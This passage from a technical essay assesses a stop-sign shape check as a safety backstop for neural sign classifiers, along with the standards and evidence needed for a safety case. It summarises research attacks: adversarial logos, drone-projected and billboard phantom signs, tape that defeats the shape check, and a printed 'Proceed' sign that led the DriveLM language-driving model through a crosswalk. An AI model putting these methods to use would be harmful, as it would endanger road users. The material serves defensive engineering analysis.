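Errors with high scores are a better test of the pair. Sitawarin and colleagues made 140 altered versions of seven well-known logos, each designed to be classified as a random GTSRB class. In a digital test, the network assigned 85.7% of them to the intended class, with an average score of 0.975. The researchers also printed two altered logos and two round signs with coloured shapes on them, and drove towards them from about 25 metres away at 16 km/h. In the frames where the detector found the object, the network output the intended class 52.5% of the time for the logos and 96.5% of the time for the other signs.

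A system could discard the unaltered logos without measuring their shape, because their scores were low and their class changed with the viewing angle. Score thresholds and comparisons between frames don't help much against the altered logos, which kept the same class, with a high score, as the car approached. Their outline is one of the few properties that still distinguished them from the sign the network reported.

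How often the veto would have worked can only be estimated by reasoning, because the study's detector looked for circles and had no octagon check. With random targets, only about three of the 140 altered logos would have been aimed at "stop". The veto rule would not apply to the rest, even if the network mistook a logo for a "priority road" sign. For those aimed at "stop", the shape check would have had to tell a circle from an octagon, which is its hardest task. At 25 metres, the corners of an octagon as large as the printed signs would stand out by just under two pixels in the 1,500-pixel camera's image.

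Training the network on manipulated images is another defence. When Sitawarin and colleagues did this, the success rate of digital logo attacks fell from 85.7% to 11.4%. Such training protects every class, while an octagon check protects only the stop sign class. Some errors remain after training, and the check could still reject those in which the network labels an object of another shape "stop".

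The test set also needs octagonal boards, because an attacker who knows about the veto can choose an object with the right outline, and the shape check will then confirm the network's mistake. The published success rates come from attacks that didn't have to get past a shape check, so they are weak evidence of how many attacks a veto would stop once people knew about it.

Sitawarin and colleagues also made signs that show one picture from the driver's eye level and another from the height of the camera. In indoor photographs taken 1.9 metres away, the network correctly named whichever picture was visible, with a score of 1.0. The network makes no error, but the driver sees a different sign from the one the camera records. The outline is the same from both heights, so the veto would reject a "stop" face shown to the camera on a round sign but accept it on an octagonal one.

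Some newer driving systems respond directly to written words. Ismail describes experiments at the University of California, Santa Cruz, on DriveLM, a driving model that processes both images and language. A printed sign reading "Proceed" led the model to choose to drive through a crosswalk with pedestrians on it. The team used simulations and a miniature car, and Ismail notes that existing self-driving cars are not necessarily at risk. Neither the veto rule nor the reverse rule applies to such a sign, because it is not a stop sign and does not have to be octagonal.

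### Damaged and hidden outlines

Snow, leaves and tape can spoil the outline of a stop sign while leaving the word "STOP" easy to read, and very little damage is enough to make the shape check fail. Suppose snow covers the top tenth of a stop sign. The lettering stays clear because it takes up roughly the middle third. Ignoring a small shift in the calculated centre, the distance from the centre to the visible top edge falls from $0.92R$ to about $0.74R$, where $R$ is the distance to a corner. This $0.18R$ dip is more than twice the 7.6% variation that distinguishes an octagon from a circle. A routine that compares distances from the centre would probably return "no octagon", and the veto rule would discard the classifier's correct answer.

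A voting method should work better, because about four fifths of the true outline is still visible. This is a geometric estimate, so the designer should test both methods on photographs of real signs with snow on them.

Someone can deliberately put tape across one edge of a stop sign, so that the shape check fails and the veto rule rejects the classifier's correct reading. This requires no knowledge of the network, whereas Eykholt and colleagues needed stickers designed for a particular network to fool the classifier. The veto rule therefore adds a new way to make a car miss a stop sign, and the test plan should count these misses along with the false stops the rule prevents.

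Blur depends on how the car is moving. If the car is turning at 20° per second, the 1,500-pixel camera rotates by 0.2° during a 10-millisecond exposure, which smears the image by about 5 pixels. The corners of a sign 24 pixels wide stand out by only one pixel, so the shape check can't measure them through that much blur. The lettering would probably be unreadable too, but the network might still output "stop" from the colour and general appearance. An exposure of 1 millisecond reduces the smear to half a pixel, but few cameras can use such a short exposure at night.

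Glare can erase part of the outline, and a second sign behind the first can add corners to it. For each type of damage, the designer can increase the severity in steps and record the level at which the classifier and the shape check each first fail. If the shape check fails when snow covers 5% of the sign and the classifier fails at 40%, the veto rule causes a missed stop at every level in between. If the classifier fails first, the veto adds no missed stops, because the classifier alone would have missed the sign.

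Recent measurements cover only the neural networks in this comparison. Hossain, Ahammed and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Drift-Aware Computer Vision Architecture for Autonomous Driving*, used a driving simulator to produce images of stop signs and six speed-limit signs, then changed the lighting, distorted the signs and added noise. YOLOv8, a widely used detector, fell from 99.0% accuracy on normal images to 81.3% on the 600 altered ones. A small CNN that classified the detector's crops fell from 99.4% to 95.2%. The images did not include snow or foliage, and both networks were trained on simulated scenes, so these figures may not hold on real roads.

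Hossain and colleagues compared the two networks' answers, as a designer would compare a classifier's with a shape check's, but their published counts are inconsistent. They report that the networks disagreed on 120 of the 600 images and were both wrong on only two. Independent errors would have overlapped on about five images, so an overlap of two would suggest that the networks complement each other well. But YOLOv8 made 112 errors and the CNN corrected 105 of them, which leaves seven shared errors. A similar subtraction from the CNN's 29 errors leaves 14. Either figure would mean that the networks failed together more often than chance predicts.

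The disagreements would be a problem on the road because the system enters a "safe state" whenever the networks differ and stays there until something resets it. That would happen on a fifth of the altered images, and according to the published counts, one of the networks was right in every such case.

### Octagons out of context

The shape check correctly measures some clearly visible octagons that don't apply to the driver or don't mean the same thing as an ordinary stop sign. The outline isn't enough to resolve any of the cases in the table.

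| Octagon | Must this driver stop? | Further evidence the car could use |
|---|---|---|
| Back of a stop sign | No | Colour |
| Stop sign in an advertisement or a projected image | No | Depth, position and a map |
| Stop sign that a truck is carrying to a building site | No | The sign moves with the truck |
| Stop sign at a junction where a police officer waves traffic through | No | The officer's signals |
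| Extended stop arm on a school bus | Yes, and the driver must wait | The bus and its flashing lights |

In *MobilBye* (2019), researchers projected traffic signs from a drone and got a moving car's driver-assistance system to accept them. They varied the signs' shape, colour and size, and the surrounding light. Ben-Gurion University's *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot* describes projections onto trees and other surfaces at night. One projection made a Mobileye 630 driver-assistance device show the driver a wrong speed limit.

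In the most relevant test for a stop-sign check, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (*Phantom of the ADAS*) added a stop sign to a digital billboard advertisement for 125 milliseconds, and a Tesla on Autopilot stopped in the middle of the road. If the displayed sign has the correct outline, a shape check will detect an octagon, and the veto rule will accept the false stop.

A timing check helps more than a shape check against an image that appears for an eighth of a second. A camera that takes ten frames a second would capture the image only once or twice, so a car that required half a second of consistent readings would ignore it. At 50 km/h, the car would travel 7 metres while waiting. The timing check doesn't work against an image that stays in place. In *bAdvertisement* (2022), researchers hid a road sign in a printed advertisement so that people would not notice it but driver-assistance systems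 would read it as real. To reject such a sign, the car needs evidence about the sign's surroundings, for example that it lies flat on a much larger surface.

The stop arm of a US school bus is an octagonal sign that folds out from the side while children get on or off. CBS News reports that all 50 states require drivers to stop for it. Drivers can continue after stopping and giving way at an ordinary stop sign, but they must stay stopped for a stop arm until the bus folds it in. A car can therefore recognise the octagon, stop correctly and still break the law by setting off too soon.

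*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), published by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, gives Waymo's account of a repeated fault in its driverless taxis. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Afterwards, cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus sometimes moved off while its stop arm was still out, because the software had calculated that they might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The report does not mention a misread sign. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles in November 2025. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

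The update did not end the incidents. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US transport accident investigator NTSB, describes a Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The car sent a query to a remote human assistant about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus, and there were no crashes.

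In November 2026, the regulator began investigating whether Waymo's software update was adequate, as The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

A shape check would probably not have prevented the failures that the recall report describes. The cars had already slowed or stopped, so confirming the octagon would have added no new information. In the January incident, a clear "octagon" result might have given the assistant a reason to look again, but the available accounts do not show whether the car had recognised the arm.

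Using a map to settle disagreements can also fail with school buses. If the car stopped at junctions and drove on elsewhere by default, it would fail to stop whenever a bus stopped between junctions and the shape check missed its stop arm. Memory can cause the opposite error, because a car that keeps a stop sign in memory until it has passed it could go on treating the arm as extended after the bus has folded it in. Tests with a school bus should therefore continue until the arm is folded in and the car has set off again.

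People can also overrule signs. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports a further recall in November 2026 concerning closed motorway lanes and junctions where a person directs traffic. At such a junction, the classifier and the shape check may both correctly identify a stop sign while an officer is waving the car through, so reading signs more accurately would not help the car decide which to obey.

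The inventors of the stop-sign check have since turned to industry. In their 2024 workflow proposal, Doran and Veljanovska use simple shapes to validate industrial objects. They describe automated driving as a "context-rich" field in which developers increasingly check classifiers with other kinds of AI, such as expert systems, which apply many stored rules about a situation. In 2025, Veljanovska and Doran again worked with industrial shapes and called driving "highly complex and context-dependent". They do not say that failed road tests prompted the change, and in 2024 they noted that an exhaustive analysis of the method had yet to be done.

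## Making the safety case to an assessor

Tests can show a designer how often the pair goes wrong. The designer also has to convince an assessor, a safety expert who did not build the system, that the remaining risk is acceptable. The designer sets out the reasons in a document called a safety case.

*The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan et al., 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim might be "the shape check rejects round signs", and the evidence might be its results on 3,000 of them. The argument explains why those 3,000 signs are a fair sample of the ones on the road. The designer splits a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can settle each one directly. An assessor should then be able to examine each piece separately, spot the weak ones, and judge the risk without testing the whole system again. The paper covers industrial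 machinery, but a safety case for a car has the same structure.

### Why learned weights are hard to defend

An engineer can trace each requirement of conventional software to the part of the program that fulfils it. But a trained network has no specification that states the right output for each input. Locherer and colleagues call this lack the "semantic gap".

*Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Bureau of Indian Standards' unchanged adoption of ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, explains how learning from data complicates testing. The training images take the place of a specification, so an assessor has no written rule to check for reading stop signs at dusk. Safety measures also interfere with each other. If the developers add 500 snowy stop signs to the training data, the network may read no-entry signs differently afterwards, and nobody can verify the effect of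 the new images in isolation. Tests based on a program's structure also help little, because one image can exercise every line of a network's code without revealing how the network will read the next image.

The classifier's weights are the hard part to verify. TR 5469 notes that developers can often use ordinary methods to verify the software that does the multiplying and adding.

Doran and Veljanovska write that in a conventional safety system, the numbers in the calculation have a meaning that engineers can justify to an authority. Engineers can justify the shape check's numbers, such as its edge threshold, in this way, but they have no comparable justification for the classifier's learned weights. Doran and Veljanovska therefore move the burden of proof from the network to the shape check, a short program that an assessor can read.

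The safety case can rely on the shape check instead of the network only for false stops, and for missed stops it still depends on the network. A number that an engineer can justify may also be wrong for some images. The edge threshold, for example, can be wrong when the sky behind the sign is bright. The assessor can at least see this by reading the rule and ask what the system does then.

### Determinism against explainability

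The inventors have given different accounts of which property matters most. In their 2024 paper on the hybrid CNN, they praised the shape check's results as fully explainable. In 2025, Veljanovska and Doran wrote that "determinism as opposed to explainability is critical" to safe AI.

Because the routine is deterministic, if it returned "octagon" for a recorded image during the assessment, it will return "octagon" for that image in the car. Investigators can also replay the images from a crash to reproduce its results. Redundant execution depends on determinism too, since a mismatch between two runs reveals a fault only if correct runs always agree. TR 5469 warns that an explanation can be clear and coherent but inaccurate or incomplete. For example, a heat map may show what influenced a network's middle layers but not how later layers determine the answer.

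TR 5469 points out that trained networks, like rule-based checks, are often deterministic, so determinism alone doesn't justify adding a shape check. Explainability is a better reason, because people who understand a rule can partly predict how it will behave on untested images. For example, an engineer can predict that a branch across one corner of a sign will cause trouble. An assessor can't make such predictions just from knowing that the classifier gives repeatable answers on tested images. TR 5469 even suggests that developers could treat an AI system like conventional software if its behaviour became completely explainable.

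The two papers may conflict less than their wording suggests. The 2024 remark is about the shape check, while the 2025 remark follows a passage on how hard it is to interpret a network's weights. Veljanovska and Doran seem to mean that safety should not wait for research on explaining networks. Still, an assessor has good reason to put explainability first, because the network is usually as deterministic as the shape check but has no rule the assessor can read.

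### What each standard covers

No single standard covers both the classifier and the shape check. ISO 26262 deals with faults in road vehicles, and ISO 21448 deals with functional insufficiency. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adds guidance for AI in production vehicles. TR 5469 applies to any industry.

| Document | Classifier | Shape check |
|---|---|---|
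| ISO 26262 | The processor and software that run the network | The whole routine and its processor |
| ISO 21448 | Misread signs | Circles accepted as octagons, octagons with a hidden corner |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Training data, weights and evaluation | A safety measure around the AI |
| TR 5469 | The AI under supervision | The non-AI supervisor |

Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems*, explain that ISO 26262 covers random hardware faults and systematic errors in hardware and software, but not failures caused by inadequate training data. For software, the standard prescribes development and testing methods instead of a maximum failure rate.

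The hazard determines how strict those methods must be. Developers rate its severity from S0 to S3, how often the situation arises from E1 to E4, and how hard it is for people to avoid harm from C0 to C3. The combination gives an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest, or "QM", meaning ordinary quality management is enough. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the table of combinations. Hard braking in traffic might rate S2 for severe injuries, E4 because traffic is common, and C3 because the driver behind can hardly avoid a crash. These ratings give ASIL C. If the car braked so gently that only light injuries were possible and almost any driver could avoid them, the rating would fall to QM however often it happened.

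ISO 26262 also lets developers split a safety requirement between two parts. A requirement at ASIL C can become one at B and one at A, or one at C and one at QM. The split is valid only if each part could fulfil the requirement by itself and the two are sufficiently independent. Doran and Veljanovska don't invoke this rule, but their proposal resembles the second kind of split, with the network at QM and the shape check at the full ASIL. The split works for false stops, because either part can prevent them by itself, but not for missed stops.

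If a network misreads a petrol-station board while everything works as built, the error is not a fault under ISO 26262, but ISO 21448 covers it. Under ISO 21448, developers look for triggering conditions, such as blur or an unfamiliar red board, and set criteria for the risk that remains. The criteria that Abbaspour and colleagues list include that a system must be at least as good overall as what it replaces and that its benefits must outweigh any new risk. In the invented example of 100,000 signs, the veto's benefits would outweigh its new risk only if a false stop did considerably more harm than a missed one.

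ISO/PAS 8800 extends both standards to AI. According to ISO's August 2024 draft, the uses of AI vary too widely, and the technology changes too quickly, for detailed requirements on each product. The draft focuses instead on how to build a safety argument for a particular project, so a designer can't simply work through a checklist. Since February 2026, a Serbian catalogue has listed ISO's published version at stage 90.92, the code for a document due for revision.

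TR 5469 sorts AI by how well existing methods can assure it and by its role in the system. The classifier's role depends on which safety claim is being made. For false stops, its wrong answers determine how often the shape check must intervene, and TR 5469 treats AI that changes the demand on a safety system as an indirect influence. For missed stops and for the other 42 sign classes, no shape check backs up the network. If its answer controls the car in those cases, it belongs at the most demanding usage level.

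The report describes what developers of non-AI supervisors should consider: which AI faults the supervisor detects, how those faults show up while the system is running, how well the supervisor performs, and what it does about a fault. In the stop-sign design, the shape check looks for non-octagons, which show up as a disagreement with the classifier. There are no published error rates to show how well the check performs. One of the report's examples of a safe back-up is switching the power off, which would not help a car approaching a junction. The supervisor of a moving system also has to act while the system can still reach a safe state, so the shape check has to deliver its result before the braking deadline.

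ISO/IEC TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469, was still in preparation in spring 2026. Part 1 will contain requirements, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence* listed it as a project in May. Its scope expressly includes non-AI functions that keep an AI system safe, so it should apply directly to the classifier and shape check. Part 2 will give guidance, according to the proposal in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*. Part 3 will give examples, and comments on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* closed on 11 April 2026. Until the requirements are final, a designer can use TR 5469 for ideas but can't claim to comply with it, because it provides information rather than requirements.

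### Signs without a shape check

Rating the network QM makes the safety case much easier, but Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm argue that errors in the unchecked sign classes still matter. This is because a QM rating comes from an analysis of malfunctions, and an AI component can create a hazard without malfunctioning.

Their example is a driver-assistance feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. An AI perception system determines whether the road is suitable. If it wrongly classifies a road as suitable, the driver may let go where the car still needs steering. The team rated unintended activation QM because the driver remains responsible for the car. They nevertheless identified a hazard with severity S2 and controllability C2 in their ISO 21448 analysis, and added a requirement that different kinds of sensing confirm the car is on a permitted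 road.

The example illustrates the argument but doesn't show how common such hazards are. Abbaspour and colleagues assumed the remaining risk was too high instead of measuring it. The QM rating is also debatable, because the table they reproduce gives QM for S2 and C2 only if the situation is rare.

Suppose a driver-assistance system reads a 30 km/h limit as 80 and the car speeds up. The developers may have rated the sign reader QM because the driver can brake, but a driver who trusts the system may react late. An octagon check can't catch this error. The designer can reasonably leave speed limits without a shape check, but the safety case still has to cover them. The evidence might come from a map of speed limits or from a cap on how quickly the car accelerates after reading a new sign.

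### Whether the two parts are independent enough

One of the two kinds of dependence covered by ISO 26262 is a cascading failure, in which a fault in one part makes the other fail. For example, the network's program might overwrite the memory in which the shape check stores its outline. The hybrid CNN has an advantage here because data flow only from the protected filter to the network. However, both run their first layer on the same processor, so the designer has to show that the unprotected software can't disturb the protected part.

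The other kind is a common cause, and the shared camera is the obvious candidate. If the camera freezes on a picture of a stop sign, the network outputs "stop" and the shape check finds an octagon in every frame, long after the car has passed the sign. A counter inside each image would reveal this fault. With such safeguards, the network and the shape check may be independent enough with respect to hardware faults, even though they share one camera.

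The first layer needs its own argument because both parts use the edges it produces, and a corrupted Sobel weight could distort them. To cause a false stop, the distorted edges would have to look like an octagon and also lead the network to output "stop", which seems unlikely. An assessor would want to see a test with deliberately corrupted weights, which Doran and Veljanovska don't report.

Blur is harder to address because no component has failed. A design can pass an analysis of shared faults under ISO 26262 and still make most of its false stops on blurred signs, and the hybrid layout's coarser image makes this worse. For functional insufficiency, the classifier and shape check probably aren't independent enough to justify multiplying their error rates, because they share a camera and first layer.

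A designer could add evidence from a source other than the camera image, such as a map, which is more independent of blur than a second routine that works on the same pixels. TR 5469 recommends combining redundancy with diversity, including different sensors and different hardware. The designer can also measure how often the shape check accepts the classifier's actual false stops, rather than assume the two are independent. That would support a claim about the pair's error rate, but it would not justify splitting an ASIL, for which ISO 26262 requires independence.

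### Tracking the network from design to car

A network passes through several programs between its design and the car, and any of them could change it by mistake. Doran and Veljanovska (2024) proposed a method for detecting such changes, which Veljanovska and Doran (2025) developed further. Their five-step method uses ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a file format that describes a network's operations, connections and weights and that many programs can read.

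1. The designer defines the untrained network in an ONNX file.
2. An ordinary training program, which needs no safety approval, sets the weights and saves a second file.
3. A validator compares the two files. If only the weights have changed, it produces an approved copy. Otherwise it lists the differences.
4. A partitioner splits the approved network into one file for a reliable processor and one for an ordinary processor, following the designer's list of parts that need protection.
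5. A second validator recombines the two files and confirms that they form the original network with the intended safety features added.

This arrangement is meant to limit cost, because approving a tool for safety work is expensive and a substantial update can mean approving it again. The validators and the partitioner are small programs that should rarely change, whereas training software such as TensorFlow is large. Veljanovska and Doran wrote the validators in Python and plan tests to match each stage of the design, from single functions up to the whole system.

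The validators can establish that the network's structure is intact. The first should report an error if the training program changed the first layer's step from four pixels to two, and the second should report one if the partitioner dropped a connection. Veljanovska and Doran do not report a trial with planted errors, so how reliably the validators find them is unknown.

Neither validator tests what the network does. If someone swapped the labels "stop" and "no entry" in the training data, the trained network would misread nearly every stop sign. Both validators would still approve it because its layers and connections would match the design. They would also approve a network trained without images of snow.

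The Sobel filter's values can drift during training. If the ONNX file lists them as ordinary weights, the first validator will accept the drift as normal training, so the designer should have the validator compare every Sobel value with the original.

A matching structure also doesn't guarantee that two processors calculate the same result. Their software may round numbers or treat pixels at the edge of the image differently. The ONNX community's Safe ONNX (SONNX) working group is addressing this by defining a version of the format for safety-critical systems. Critical Software's *Dependable AI* lists Airbus, Thales and the University of Minho among its members.

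The company, itself a member, announced two papers accepted for conferences in 2026. The first specifies network operations mathematically and proves that a detailed implementation follows the specification. The second does the same for whole networks of connected operations. Developers could test faster software against the resulting reference program by running both on the same images and comparing the outputs. This would strengthen the evidence that a processor runs the network as written, but it would not show that the network reads signs correctly. The safe version of ONNX was still under development.

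### A safety case for false stops

The sketch below breaks down the claim "no false stop causes hard braking". The claim is limited to hard braking because a car that slows gently when the classifier and the shape check disagree will sometimes brake for an object that isn't a stop sign. The labels describe the published evidence for the stop-sign design.

- The car brakes hard for a stop sign only after the shape check has found an octagon.
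  - A definition of the veto rule: present
  - Tests of the program that applies it, including late and outdated results: missing
- The shape check computes what its specification requires.
  - A specification with a stated tolerance: missing
  - Protection of the edge filter against hardware faults: partial, since the inventors describe and time it but do not test it with injected faults
  - Proof or tests of the later steps: missing
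- An octagon means that this driver faces a stop sign.
  - Laws on the sign's shape: partial, since they differ between countries
  - The rate at which the check accepts other shapes, for each image size: missing
  - A way to exclude octagons that don't apply to the driver: missing
- The classifier and the shape check rarely fail together.
  - An analysis of everything they share: missing
  - The check's results on the classifier's false stops: missing
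- The car runs the same network that the developers tested.
  - The ONNX validators: partial, since they compare structure and not behaviour

An assessor would probably object first to the word "no". Locherer and colleagues ask for precise, measurable claims, such as fewer than one false stop in a stated number of kilometres. Most of the missing items are ordinary engineering work. The error rates matter most, because without them nobody can tell whether the classifier and shape check together meet any such limit.

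In 2024, Doran and Veljanovska wrote that an exhaustive analysis was "still outstanding", partly because they lacked a workflow to structure it. The 2025 paper describes the workflow in more detail but does not contain the analysis.

Some evidence can come only from cars in use. Locherer and colleagues recommend using safety performance indicators to monitor whether a claim in the safety case still holds. In their example, a system that overlooks a person in more than five successive frames has violated a claim, and the developers have to find out why. For the stop-sign pair, the car could record every accepted "stop" that a map or later frames contradict. If the count rose, the developers would know that the claim about false stops no longer holds, perhaps because they have retrained the network.

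The assessor will also want a second tree, for the claim that no missed stop sends the car into a junction. The veto rule can't support that claim, because it adds missed stops. The evidence would have to come from the network's test results, the reverse rule, and whatever else makes the car slow down at a junction, such as a map or detection of crossing traffic.
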